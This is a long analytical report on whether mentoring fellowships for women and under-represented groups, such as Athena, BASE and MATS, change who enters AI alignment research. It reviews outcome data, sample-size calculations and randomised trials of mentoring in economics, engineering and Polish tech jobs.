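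Short also wrote that past participants had gone on to MATS and other AI safety research programmes. This is better evidence than an opinion, because someone outside Athena had to judge the fellows good enough to admit. But she did not say how many had done so, and there seems to be no public list of what the 13 fellows do now.

### Would they have got in anyway?

In an early discussion of the programme, Short wrote that people would have to wait and "let the results speak for themselves". When Short appealed for money for a second round, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who also mentors MATS fellows, asked how much difference Athena had made, since participants who went on to MATS might have got in without it. He had looked through her application and the website and still didn't have a good sense of this.

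Short replied that she had not asked fellows about this directly and was not sure that asking was the best way to find out. She agreed that 13 people provided few data points. She was working on a retrospective and offered to share it with interested potential funders. Some funders may have seen it, but about two years later Athena does not appear to have published it.

Nanda was asking about the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants went on to do and what they would have done without it. Suppose eight of Athena's 13 fellows now work in alignment. The organisers couldn't tell from that count how many researchers Athena had added to the field. It would be two if six of the eight would have got there anyway, but seven if only one would have.

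A few places at MATS are weak evidence that Athena helped its fellows get in. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that about 8% of women's applications passed over four cohorts. If 13 women with average chances each applied once, we would expect one to pass, and there would be about a one in four chance of two or more passing. Athena's fellows probably had better chances than that before they started, because Short chose them from people with some research or technical experience. If six had got into MATS, luck and selection would be a much less convincing explanation.

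Short's doubt about asking people is reasonable. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise and let them choose several answers. Half said they might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied independently and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Those answers cover only that summer. Someone who would have spent it at a technology company could still have moved into alignment a year later, in which case MATS only made the move happen sooner.

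Asking fellows what they would have done without the programme takes little effort, however, and would have given funders some evidence of whether Athena changed who entered the field. A fellow who said she would otherwise have stayed in her old job, and who now works in alignment, would be better evidence of that than favourable ratings.

### BASE's targets

BASE published its targets before its first cohort began, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. The table compares them with the most comparable figures MATS has published.

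| Measure | BASE's target | Nearest MATS figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who complete the programme | At least 80% | None comparable |
| Fellows who finish a project and publish something written | At least 70% | 75% (2024 extension) |
| Fellows who move to a job, internship or further fellowship | At least 60% | 78% doing alignment work (2024 alumni survey) |
| Graduates who would recommend it | At least 80% | Average rating of 9.2 out of 10 (an earlier cohort) |
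| New professional contacts for each fellow | 10–15 | Median of 5 (same cohort) |

BASE also wanted at least 70% of mentors to be highly satisfied with how well prepared and engaged their fellows were. Over three years, it expects fellows to produce 15 to 20 "high-impact" pieces of research.

BASE has not yet published how many of its first fellows finished, how many wrote anything or where they went next. The first cohort was due to end in July, so it should already know how many completed the programme and published their work.

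The target for jobs and further fellowships will take longer to assess. MATS found it difficult to judge a fellow's research and career until 3 to 12 months after a programme. For BASE's first fellows, that period runs from now until next summer.

The target for written work is ambitious. The 75% figure comes from 36 fellows in a four-month MATS extension who had already completed the main programme, and it counts forum posts and code as publications. BASE hopes for almost as much from people who spend eight weeks on a project part-time, although a public blog post counts. The target for contacts also looks high for a remote programme. The median fellow in one MATS cohort made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators.

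Reaching the 60% target for next positions would be encouraging but hard to interpret. A fellow who goes from BASE to another training programme counts towards the target but may never work in the field. If 12 of 20 fellows succeeded, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78% because of chance. BASE would also need to know how many fellows would have found such a position without its help.

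BASE could test its claim that its fellows would not otherwise work on AI safety by finding out how many of the rest of its 345 finalists now do. If hardly any of them work on AI safety by next summer, the claim will look much stronger. If a third of them do, compared with 60% of the fellows, more than half of the fellows who entered the field would probably have done so anyway.

### Magnify Mentoring and the forecasting scheme

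Magnify Mentoring had 203 mentees in 51 countries in 2024–25, according to its impact report. Among those who answered a survey, it counted 24 changes of plan and 10 "accelerations", which presumably means that mentoring helped someone carry out an existing plan sooner. Even if nobody who skipped the survey changed plans, the 24 changes amount to about 12% of all mentees. Magnify also described five cases in which mentoring an organisation's leader had helped the organisation.

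A change of plan is closer to what Nanda asked about than a satisfaction score is, because it is something the person did differently. But people often look for a mentor when they are already thinking about changing career, and some of the 24 would have made the change without a mentor. The published totals cover every kind of career and do not show how many mentees chose alignment.

When asked whether they would recommend Magnify, mentees gave it an average of 8.87 out of 10, and 9.13 in the latest round. Participants can rate a programme highly even when its effects are small. TASO's *Brighton Efficacy Pilot Report 2023* (2023), an evaluation of mentoring at the University of Brighton, found that students were generally satisfied and mostly felt they had achieved their goals. It found modest evidence that mentoring helped them progress in their courses in the short term, and no evidence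 of an effect on other outcomes.

Less is known about the 2023 forecasting scheme for women, non-binary and transgender people. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* confirms that the scheme ran but gives no results. Mentees were supposed to produce original research, so finished projects would have been easy to count. The report lists 19 pieces of research that Epoch produced that year but does not link any of them to the mentees.

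### What MATS alumni say helped them

MATS is open to everyone, but its alumni surveys are the best available evidence on how a fellowship helps people into the field. The more recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, most of them worked at AI safety organisations. They credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with skills.

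These alumni chose to answer, and MATS warns that they were more engaged and successful than alumni in general. It advises treating the results as an upper bound.

In an earlier survey, from the first half of 2024, 72 alumni responded, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. MATS reports that 78% of them were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Because the rest didn't respond, the share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were.

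When MATS asked the earlier respondents how it had helped them in job applications, they most often mentioned research or technical skills (49%), while 38% mentioned a record that employers could recognise. The two surveys reached different people and may have asked different questions, so it is unclear whether MATS's benefits had changed. The 2024 survey also found that 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and that 82% rated their peers as a major source of value, compared with 72% for their mentors.

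If contacts and a better CV help participants most, a short programme could be useful even with little time to teach. But when a woman gets a job because a fellowship improved her CV, another candidate misses out, and the field has no more researchers than before. If that candidate was a man, women's share still rises, so a programme could change who enters the field without enlarging it.

Athena and BASE cannot count on the same benefit to fellows' CVs, because fewer employers will have heard of them. They may have to rely more on mentors' introductions. Belonging to a group of fellows doesn't help everyone either. One MATS alumnus described the experience as slightly negative and said it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. People who feel that way are probably less likely to answer an alumni survey.

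### How many people would a fair test need?

Suppose that 30% of suitable applicants would enter the field without a programme and 50% would enter with it. That would be a large effect. To detect it, organisers would need to compare participants with similar people who did not take part. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

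where *p*₁ is the share who enter without the programme and *p*₂ is the share who enter with it. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its power), and only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is no effect. For a rise from 30% to 50%,

*n* = 7.85 × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5] / 0.2² ≈ 90.

The required number falls quickly as the effect grows.

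| Enter without the programme | Enter with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | About 353 |
| 30% | 50% | About 90 |
| 30% | 60% | About 39 |
| 30% | 70% | About 21 |

Athena's first round had 13 fellows. If they were compared with 13 people outside the programme, a test would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who enter the field. For an 80% chance, Athena would have to raise that share to about 78%, which is more than anyone could reasonably expect of a mentoring programme. A result from a group this small would therefore be uninformative, whether it was good or disappointing.

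In the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a larger programme, 30 women met the mentors' standard, more than twice as many as took part in Athena's first round. But that is only a third of the number needed for one of the two groups.

Data on the whole field would not solve the problem, because a programme as small as Athena would barely change them. Raising the share of Athena's fellows who enter the field from 30% to 50% would add two or three women for every 13 fellows. In a field of about 600 technical researchers, that would raise women's share by roughly 0.4 percentage points. Even MATS, whose applicants have become more mixed over four cohorts, says it cannot tell whether its own efforts or changes in the wider pool caused this.

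Counting entrants also gives each one equal weight. MATS thought it plausible that one to five fellows in its summer 2023 cohort would account for most of that cohort's impact. If Athena is similar, its value could depend on whether one exceptional person would have found the field without it. A detailed interview with her might settle that question, but no statistical test could.

### Tests the programmes could run

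Every competitive programme rejects applicants, and organisers can compare its fellows with the rejected applicants who were about as strong. Comparing fellows with everyone who was rejected would be misleading, because the fellows were stronger to begin with.

The most reliable way to find out whether a programme changes who enters the field is to assign some places by lot. Organisers would admit the few applicants they were sure about, reject those who were clearly not ready, and draw lots among the rest. A year or two later, they would compare the applicants who won a place in the draw with those who did not. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have differed at the start only in whether they were offered a place.

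A lottery would probably do little harm to the quality of a cohort. MATS found that applications are a poor guide to how well fellows later perform, so reviewers who choose between two similar candidates are already partly guessing. Mentors may still dislike having a fellow chosen at random, so each mentor could name two people they would be equally happy to supervise, and the organisers could toss a coin to choose between them. Athena's 12 mentors would supply 12 pairs per round, so it would take eight rounds to reach 90.

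Organisers could finish sooner by tracking several unsuccessful applicants for each fellow, since finding out where someone works takes far less effort than mentoring them. With three per fellow, about 63 fellows would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. BASE could nearly reach that number in three cohorts of 20 if it chose each cohort at random from 80 finalists of similar strength. It had more than four times that many finalists for its first cohort, and it runs two cohorts a year.

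Some people who lost the draw would join another programme, such as SPAR or MATS. The results would then show how BASE compares with the alternatives rather than with no mentoring. That may be the more useful comparison for a donor deciding whether to fund BASE.

A programme that doesn't want a lottery can compare the people just above its cut-off with those just below. In summer 2026, MATS used a score to choose about 600 of its 2,200 applicants for the final stage, but this cut-off is poorly suited to the comparison. Mentors almost never ranked the applicants with the lowest scores in that stage, so people just above the line had hardly any better chance of a fellowship than people just below it. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports a further problem, which is that three other routes let in some people whose scores were too low.

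Comparing the last applicants to get offers with those on the waiting list would work better. MATS made about 120 offers that summer and put about 63 other people on its waiting list. If women's share of the list was the same as among those who passed, it included about 18 women. Five such cohorts would supply 90, which would take less than two years at three cohorts a year. However, not all of these women would be close to the cutoff for an offer. Some would also reapply and get in later, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller than it was.

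Small programmes will have to combine several years of results whichever method they choose. They could also pool results with one another if they agreed on what counts as entering the field and when to check. A pooled result would show whether such programmes help on average, but it could hide a good programme among weaker ones. Timing matters because older cohorts have had longer to find jobs and publish. According to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, comparing raw publication rates between cohorts mixes the fellowship's effect with the effect of time since it ended. Checking everyone 18 months after their own programme finished would avoid this.

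Programmes could collect all of this without relying on surveys. When MATS found its 2024 data incomplete, it began looking up where each alumnus worked, which is usually public. Other programmes could do the same for rejected applicants, as long as the application form told people about it. At ten minutes a person, BASE could check 20 fellows and 60 finalists in about 13 hours.

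## What have trials of mentoring in other fields found?

Mentoring has helped women enter or stay in male-dominated careers in several randomised trials, which assign places by lot. Four months of mentoring in Poland raised women's chance of having a technology job a year later by 15 percentage points. A two-day workshop for women economists made them about 11 points more likely to hold a tenured or tenure-track job. The trials were small, and some of their other results showed no clear effect or could be due to chance. None tested Athena's format, a retreat followed by remote research mentoring, against no programme.

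### The two studies Athena cited

When Short announced Athena, she cited two studies in support of women-only teaching. According to Short, Cox and Fisher's *A Qualitative Investigation of an All-Female Group in a Software Engineering Course* (2008) found that women in a single-sex group reported more enjoyment, motivation and support, and did better than the all-male groups in the class. The second study, *From marginality to legitimate peripherality* (2007), which Short cited as Kahveci (2008), examined a college support programme for women in science, mathematics and engineering in the south-eastern United States.

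A reader of the announcement thought neither study had much scientific merit. The reader counted seven participants in the first and 74 in the second, and objected that neither had a control group or random assignment. The reader thought the second study showed mainly that participants liked the programme. The only student that study described as changing her main subject had moved from biology to exercise physiology.

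The criticism of the designs is fair. Cox and Fisher call their study qualitative, and it covers one group of students on one course project. If that group beat the all-male groups, the reason could be that it was all female or that these women were good at software engineering. Comparing them with similar women in mixed groups would have been more useful.

The abstract of the Kahveci paper describes case studies of three women, along with a questionnaire and interviews, over two and a half academic years. These methods can show what students value in a programme and how it might help them, but not how many would have given up science without it. The paper draws the fairly modest conclusion that the programme "demonstrated a great potential" to bring marginalised students into science.

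The reader also complained that the researchers had not blinded anyone or published their plans in advance. Those standards are harder to meet. A student can see that her group is all female, so she can't be blinded to it, and the team behind the economics workshop registered their trial only after it had started.

### What the randomised trials measured

Stronger evidence comes from three research projects that assigned mentoring places at random. It helps to separate the effects of mentoring on belonging, careers and output, because a programme can improve one without improving the others.

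| Kind of outcome | Programme | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging | Female peer mentors for engineering students | Sense of belonging during the first year | Steady, but fell among students without a mentor |
| Entering a field | Mentoring in Poland | Technology job after 12 months | About 61%, against 46% |
| Entering a field | Online portfolio course in Poland | Technology job after 12 months | About 38%, against 27% |
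| Staying in a field | Workshop for economists | Tenured or tenure-track job | 11 points higher |
| Staying in a field | Female peer mentors | Engineering degree | 79%, against 66% (could be chance) |
| Output | Workshop for economists | Publications before tenure | 1.6 more |
| Output | Female peer mentors | Grades | No difference |

### A two-day workshop for economists

CeMENT is a mentoring programme for women in economics, run by a committee of the American Economic Association. Every two years from 2004 to 2014, it held a workshop for junior academics at universities where promotion depends heavily on research. Participants in the early workshops were about three years past their doctorates, and most wanted tenure, a permanent academic post.

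The workshop grouped four or five participants with one or two senior women in the same research area. Everyone circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand and got about an hour of comments on it. The senior women also held panel discussions on publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and combining work with family life.

More women applied than the workshops could take. The organisers removed unsuitable applications, sorted the rest by research area and drew lots within each area. They told all applicants that the choice was random, so the women who missed out had no reason to see rejection as a judgement of their work.

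*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) compared the careers of 126 women who attended mentoring workshops with those of 91 women who were not selected in a random draw for places. Participants in the first three workshops rated them 6.63 out of 7 on average. The study found little sign of an effect on careers after one year. After five years, the women who attended in 2004 had about three more publications than the control group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal.

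Those five-year results come from only 79 women. By chance, the draw for the 2006 workshop also gave a place to every applicant from a top-ten department, leaving none in that year's control group. When Blau and colleagues adjusted for applicants' earlier jobs and publications, the five-year estimates fell slightly, to 2.7 publications and 20 points, and the effect on grants was no longer clear.

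*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020), the final evaluation, covers 365 women from all six workshops, four to fourteen years after the workshops.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points |
| Tenured at a top-50 institution | 12.6% | +9.3 points |
| Tenured at an institution outside the top 200 | 18.6% | −12.0 points |
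| Tenured anywhere | 55.1% | −5.3 points (could be chance) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 |

The workshop seems to have kept more women in academia and helped some of them get tenure at better-known institutions. It did not raise the total number with tenure, although the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 6. Top departments have a limited number of permanent posts, so some of the women probably got posts that would otherwise have gone to other candidates.

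The effect on tenured and tenure-track jobs is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 22 points. Ginther and colleagues tested several definitions of a top institution, and the effect on tenure was clear for the top 50, borderline for the top 30 and unclear for the top 100 and top 200. With this many comparisons, one or two could look impressive by chance. Ginther and colleagues also describe an increase of 0.15 in the number of grants as significant, but in their table it narrowly misses even a lenient threshold.

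Of the 163 women in the control group, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended a workshop. Ginther and colleagues still compared the women by their original draw, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who got in later. Comparing them by attendance would have undone the benefit of the lottery, because the most persistent applicants would have moved out of the control group. An alignment programme that chose participants by lottery would need the same method, since rejected applicants often reapply.

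The extra publications and grants seem to explain almost half of the workshop's effect on tenure at top-30 institutions and about a third at top-50 institutions. Ginther and colleagues suggest that role models, contacts and advice on how universities work could explain some of the rest. Many participants kept in touch for years, so the help may have continued long after the two-day workshop.

### Older students as mentors

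Researchers recruited 150 women who were starting engineering degrees at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They gave 52 a female mentor, 51 a male mentor and 47 no mentor. The mentors were older engineering students, and a typical pair met four times in a year. The women did not know that the study was about mentoring, so they were less likely to give answers to please the researchers.

Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences*, reported the early results. Students' sense of belonging in engineering fell during the first year if they had a male mentor or none, but held steady if they had a female mentor. Male and female mentors met their students equally often, and students found them equally supportive but felt somewhat closer to the female mentors.

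*Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts* (Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta, 2022) followed the same students until a year after graduation.

| Outcome | No mentor | Male mentor | Female mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after the first year | 89% | 82% | 100% |
| Took an engineering internship | 61% | 65% | 82% |
| Graduated in engineering | 66% | 71% | 79% |
| Graduated in any science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject | 81% | 78% | 92% |

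The first-year result had faded by graduation. About a fifth of the women with female mentors had left engineering by then too, and the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance. Some of those who left had moved to computer science, mathematics, chemistry or biology, which explains why the gap is clearer when the comparison includes all of these subjects. A move from engineering to computer science would hardly count as a loss for alignment research.

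Even the broader result depends on which group the women with female mentors are compared with. Wu and colleagues found a significant difference between these women and everyone else in the study. When women with female mentors are compared only with women who had no mentor, a gap as large as the one observed would appear about 9% of the time if mentoring made no difference.

The trial was too small to establish or rule out a lasting effect on who becomes an engineer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in engineering degrees from 66% to 79%, it would have needed about 180 women in each group, but it had about 50.

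In a trial of peer mentoring for women in college, mentors did not improve grades. A US Department of Education review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences* (2021), gave the trial its top rating for design. First-year grades averaged 3.11 among students with a mentor and 3.09 among those without. Women with male mentors kept steadier grades over the first two years than women without a mentor, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the degree.

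Mentoring may work by keeping capable people confident rather than by making them better at their subject. Wu and colleagues found that confidence in engineering skills best explained the later benefits, while Dennehy and Dasgupta had found that a sense of belonging mattered most for career plans in the first year. Both explanations are less certain than the main results, because the researchers assigned mentors at random but could not assign confidence or belonging.

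### Meeting or reading about role models

A mentor is also a role model, and just seeing that someone similar has succeeded might help. Wu and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that women and ethnic minorities in science got higher test scores and grades as a result of reading about or meeting successful members of their own group. It also increased their confidence and sense of belonging.

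Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and researchers typically measured the effects once or followed participants for no more than about two weeks. The results therefore offer little evidence about whether someone would still be in the field years later. For a programme like Athena, they support inviting senior women to speak at a retreat, but not relying on a few talks to change careers.

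### Moving into technology in Poland

The Polish trials come closest to the aims of alignment programmes, because they followed women who wanted to enter a new field. Dare IT, a social enterprise, ran two programmes with researchers from Stanford and Northeastern universities. In the first, senior women in technology met their mentees one to one for four months, introduced them to hiring managers and taught them to use professional contacts.

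In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) evaluated a mentoring programme that had about five applicants for each place. Mentors chose candidates they wanted to work with, and the researchers then picked one at random from each pair of those candidates. The trial shows that at least some mentors will accept a random choice between two suitable candidates.

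After a year, women who won the draw were 15 percentage points more likely to have a technology job than those who lost, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points. They had also gained about 53 more LinkedIn connections. The mentoring trial had 150 participants, so the true effect on jobs could be quite modest or very large.

The second programme was an online course without individual mentors. Participants completed six assignments based on real business problems, one every two weeks, and discussed them with one another. They finished with a project to show employers, such as a design for a mobile app. The course raised the share of participants with a technology job by 11 percentage points (roughly 2 to 20). It cost $15 per participant, or about $140 for each additional woman in a technology job.

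The two programmes attracted different women, so the trials do not show that mentoring works better than the course. Among applicants who did not get a place, 46% of those who applied for mentoring had a technology job after a year, compared with 27% of those who applied for the course. Mentoring helped experienced workers more, while the course helped women with less than five years' experience more. A finished project is probably most useful to someone who has little else to show an employer.

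Athey and Palikot took job information from LinkedIn profiles. A programme that teaches people to network might also lead them to update their profiles, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Their definition of a "technology job" includes many non-technical roles at technology companies, though not those in finance, law or human resources.

Short training courses rarely produce results this good. Athey and Palikot cite a review of more than 200 studies of training for unemployed people, which found almost no effect on employment in the short term and modest gains two or three years later. The women in Poland had chosen to change career and were applying to a growing industry, so they may have been easier to help.

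### Who benefits from a mentor?

The programme's effect on the women the Polish mentors chose was 48% larger than it would have been for applicants picked at random. But mentors differed in a way that matters for any fellowship that selects by merit.

Experienced mentors and those who had been managers tended to choose women with weaker job prospects, and their mentees gained more. Less experienced mentors preferred applicants who would probably have found a technology job anyway, so their mentees could look very successful afterwards even if the mentoring had changed little.

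A simple formula based on six facts, including age, education and location, did 11% better than the mentors. Athey and Palikot could build it only because they had already measured who benefited. No alignment programme has comparable data. MATS's current analyses predict how well fellows will perform rather than how much the fellowship will change their careers.

### Remote coaching for researchers

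The closest match to Athena's format comes from American biomedicine. Between 2014 and 2019, a national mentoring network tried four ways of coaching early-career scientists to write grant proposals. All four began with in-person training and continued with online meetings, in groups or one to one.

*Variations of a group coaching intervention to support early-career biomedical researchers* describes a later trial that randomly assigned groups to four versions of this coaching. Because the trial compares these versions with each other, it can help organisers choose between them, but it can't show how participants would have done without coaching.

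Another trial tested career coaching for doctoral students, to bring more women and ethnic minorities into university posts. *The Academy for Future Science Faculty* (Thakore, Naffziger-Hirsch and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial's design. The coaching supplemented normal scientific supervision, according to *Career Coaches as a Source of Vicarious Learning*, a study of the same programme. Many newcomers to alignment have no supervisor, so a mentor could make more difference to them, but would also have to do more of the work of guiding them.

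Recent reviewers still consider the evidence on coaching weak. *Rigorous evaluation needed to advance coaching in the biomedical workforce*, a review from July 2026, cites studies that link coaching to greater confidence and resilience and less burnout, but calls for better tests. Nine years earlier, Dennehy and Dasgupta similarly complained that most of the mentoring studies they reviewed had no proper comparison group or relied on participants' own accounts of how much mentoring had helped.

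*Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* reports benefits from PROGRESS, a mentoring programme for women studying science. The study compared participants with similar students outside the programme instead of assigning students at random. This comparison is fair only if the researchers matched the groups on everything that affects both joining the programme and staying in science. Ambition, for example, probably affects both and is hard to measure.

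### Black in AI

Affinity groups, which bring together people who share an identity, have supported newcomers to machine learning since before most alignment programmes existed. Black in AI began after the researcher Timnit Gebru counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a major AI conference in 2016. It later grew to about 3,800 members in more than 50 countries, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*.

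Black in AI's academic programme helps Black students apply for graduate study. Its mentoring started with five participants and had accepted 95 by the 2019–20 academic year, when almost 250 applicants received some kind of help. Eight of the 13 Black students in one incoming computer science doctoral group at the University of California, Berkeley, had taken part in the programme.

That figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the programme got them in. If about 60% of strong Black applicants to Berkeley had joined Black in AI's programme, we would expect about eight of the 13 to come from it even if the mentoring had no effect.

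Berkeley had also stopped using the GRE, an expensive entrance exam that Black in AI had campaigned against. Rediet Abebe, who directed the group and taught at Berkeley, said results improved for other applicants too. Dropping the exam may therefore have mattered more than the mentoring, although Black in AI could claim some credit for both.

The account of one Black in AI member, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, is more direct evidence, but it covers only one career. She was thinking of leaving AI when she came across one of the group's workshops in 2017, and she doubts she would have stayed in the field without it. She later started a doctorate at Berkeley. But the MacArthur Foundation, which had given Black in AI $460,000, chose to feature her, so she is unlikely to be typical.

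### How far do the results apply to alignment?

The CeMENT workshop is the best guide to what Athena's retreat might achieve. Both bring women together for a few days with senior people in their field. But CeMENT's participants already had doctorates and nearly all had jobs, so the workshop helped them continue in their profession. Athena's fellows are still trying to enter their field, as the women in Poland were.

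How much a mentor's gender matters probably also depends on the mentee's career stage. The engineering students were about 18 and had just started university. Dennehy and Dasgupta expect female mentors to become less important as women gain experience, which would help a field with few senior women. Even experienced engineers can be beginners in alignment, however, and nobody has tested the prediction there.

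If female mentors do matter, the trials suggest two ways to manage with few of them. CeMENT assigned one or two senior women to each small group, and at that ratio a cohort the size of Athena's first would need only three to six. The mentors in the engineering trial were students a few years ahead, so women who have recently finished MATS or Anthropic's fellowship could mentor newcomers, though someone more senior might still have to judge the research.

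Mentoring could have smaller effects in alignment because of how fellowships select applicants. CeMENT drew lots among all suitable applicants, so its results apply to a typical suitable applicant. Alignment fellowships usually try to pick the strongest, who may need help least. To change who enters the field, a fellowship would sometimes have to choose a promising applicant with few other options over one with several. Mentors who need good research within three months may be reluctant to do that.

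The number of jobs is probably the largest difference between Poland's technology sector and technical AI safety. The Polish sector employed 250,000 people in 2021, so a few more women looking for work there would barely affect anyone else. Technical AI safety has far fewer jobs, so a woman who gets one is more likely to do so in place of another candidate, unless employers and funders also create more posts.

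Mentoring in Poland had an effect of 26 points among women in small towns but only 3 points in Warsaw, which is the most relevant result for programmes outside the main centres. People far from an industry may gain most from introductions, which would support the approach of BASE and ILINA. But the difference between the two groups is very uncertain and could be due to chance. These women also lived in the same country as the employers, whereas a fellow in Nairobi may need a visa as well as an introduction.

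The trials provide almost no evidence on mentoring for Black researchers. Only about four of the 150 engineering students were Black, and the main results for economists and for women in Poland are not broken down by race. Dennehy and Dasgupta think mentors from the same group could also help Black and Latino students, but their trial did not test this.

If Athena had the same effect as the mentoring in Poland, its first 13 fellows would include about two women who would not otherwise have entered the field. At the estimated cost of the first round, that would be about $37,000 per additional woman. Any effect on publications could take longer to appear, since the economists' results were much clearer after three to five years than after one.

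## Would a more varied field do better alignment research?

A more varied field would probably do slightly better alignment research, mainly because a field that puts off able people has fewer of them to choose from. This would be true even if women and men did the same kind of research. The evidence that mixed teams have better ideas is weaker, and there is almost none on whether a more varied group of alignment researchers would make fewer shared mistakes about risk. Some people also want wider participation because AI will affect everyone, which is an argument about who should have a say rather than about the quality of research.

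### A larger pool of candidates

Suppose that 75 men and 75 women are suited to alignment research, and that the two groups are equally able. Fifty of the women never apply, because they haven't heard of the field or expect to feel out of place. A fellowship with ten places then has 100 applicants, a quarter of whom are women. Women also made up a quarter of applicants to MATS for winter 2024–25.

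The table assumes that the fellowship can identify the best candidates perfectly and that ability follows a bell curve, with an average score of 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115.

| | 100 candidates | 150 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the ten fellows | 126 | 129 |
| Rank of the weakest fellow among all 150 | About 15th | 10th |
| Chance of getting the best of the 150 | 67% | 100% |

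On average, the smaller pool lacks three or four of the ten best people. The fellowship replaces them with candidates who are nearly as good, so the average score falls by only about three points.

Real fellowships would lose less than this because they cannot rank people perfectly. The loss is proportional to the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Applications to MATS explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6 and a loss of one or two points. The correlation among all applicants is probably higher, since those figures cover only people who got in.

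MATS had 2,210 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. On the same assumptions, 50% more applicants would still raise its fellows' average score by about 2.5 points, nearly as much as in the small example. The chance of missing the best person may matter more than the average, because MATS thought that one to five fellows could account for most of a cohort's impact.

The talent argument is weaker if the people who stay away would not enjoy the work or would be worse at it. Many women who might have become alignment researchers also chose other subjects at school or university, before the field could put them off, so a fellowship for people with technical skills will not recruit them.

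The argument does not favour women over other groups either. A fellowship gains just as much from recruiting an equally able engineer in Lagos who had never heard of it, or a 50-year-old physicist who assumed it was for recent graduates. It would do best to recruit wherever it can find the most able people for its money.

### Does gender matter to technical work?

When Claire Short announced Athena, she wrote that knowledge in male-dominated sciences usually broadens as more women join, and linked to a 2014 *National Geographic* article in support. One reader pointed out that most of the article's examples were of male researchers overlooking women's needs, such as drugs and seat belts that work for women's bodies.

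The reader thought gender had little relevance to interpretability or most other current alignment research, because AI systems are neither male nor female. The reader accepted that women might help identify values that AI systems should promote.

A reasonable objection to the claim that women bring special insight to technical problems is that a woman who studies how a language model adds two numbers is presumably looking for the same mechanism as a man would.

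Another reader gave Short a simpler argument for Athena, that the field needs everyone it can get. If able women stay away because they feel unwelcome, the field loses their work, even if that work would have been indistinguishable from a man's. The objection therefore doesn't refute this argument. The claim that women or Black researchers would also have different and better ideas needs further evidence.

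### New ideas in doctoral theses

In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to find the main concepts in each abstract, then counted the pairs of concepts that no earlier thesis had linked. One thesis, for example, was the first to link HIV with monkeys. The median thesis made four new links, and about a fifth made none.

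After adjustment for discipline, university and year, women made more new links between subjects in their theses than men did, and non-white students made more than white students. But later theses were less likely to use the links made by women and non-white students. Women tended to link more distant subjects, and other researchers seldom adopt such links, which partly explains why women's links were used less.

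New ideas also seemed to help students' careers less if their gender was in the minority in their discipline. Among students with a typical number of new links, those in the minority were about 3.5% less likely than the majority to become research faculty. Among students with far more new links than usual, the gap was 9.5%. Hofstra and colleagues conclude that academia undervalues new ideas from under-represented groups.

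The study is good evidence that these groups' theses differ, but not that their ideas are better. With more than 800,000 theses in the main comparison, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. A new link can be a bad idea, and other researchers may have ignored some links because they were not useful.

Choice of topic could also explain some of the difference. One of the study's examples is a thesis by Londa Schiebinger, a pioneer in research on gender bias in science, a subject women may be more likely to choose. If women more often study new topics within a discipline, they will make more new links without being more inventive on any given topic. It is unclear whether the same would happen in interpretability, where a mentor often proposes the project.

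The National Association of Scholars' sceptical essay *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science* suggests that the study may show the opposite of what it claims. The essay also suggests that people in a deliberately diverse group may think less freely because they worry about one another's sensitivities. Doctoral theses cannot settle this second point, because each is mostly one person's work.

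### Mixed teams in medicine

In *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) studied 6.6 million medical papers published between 2000 and 2019. They counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. Papers by large mixed-gender teams had a 48% chance of being novel, against a base rate of 44%. These papers also had a 10.2% chance of being among the most cited 5%, compared with 8.9% for papers by same-gender teams of equal size.

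In relative terms, these are increases of 9% and 15%. Mixed teams did better on novelty in 43 of 45 medical subfields and on citations in 30, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

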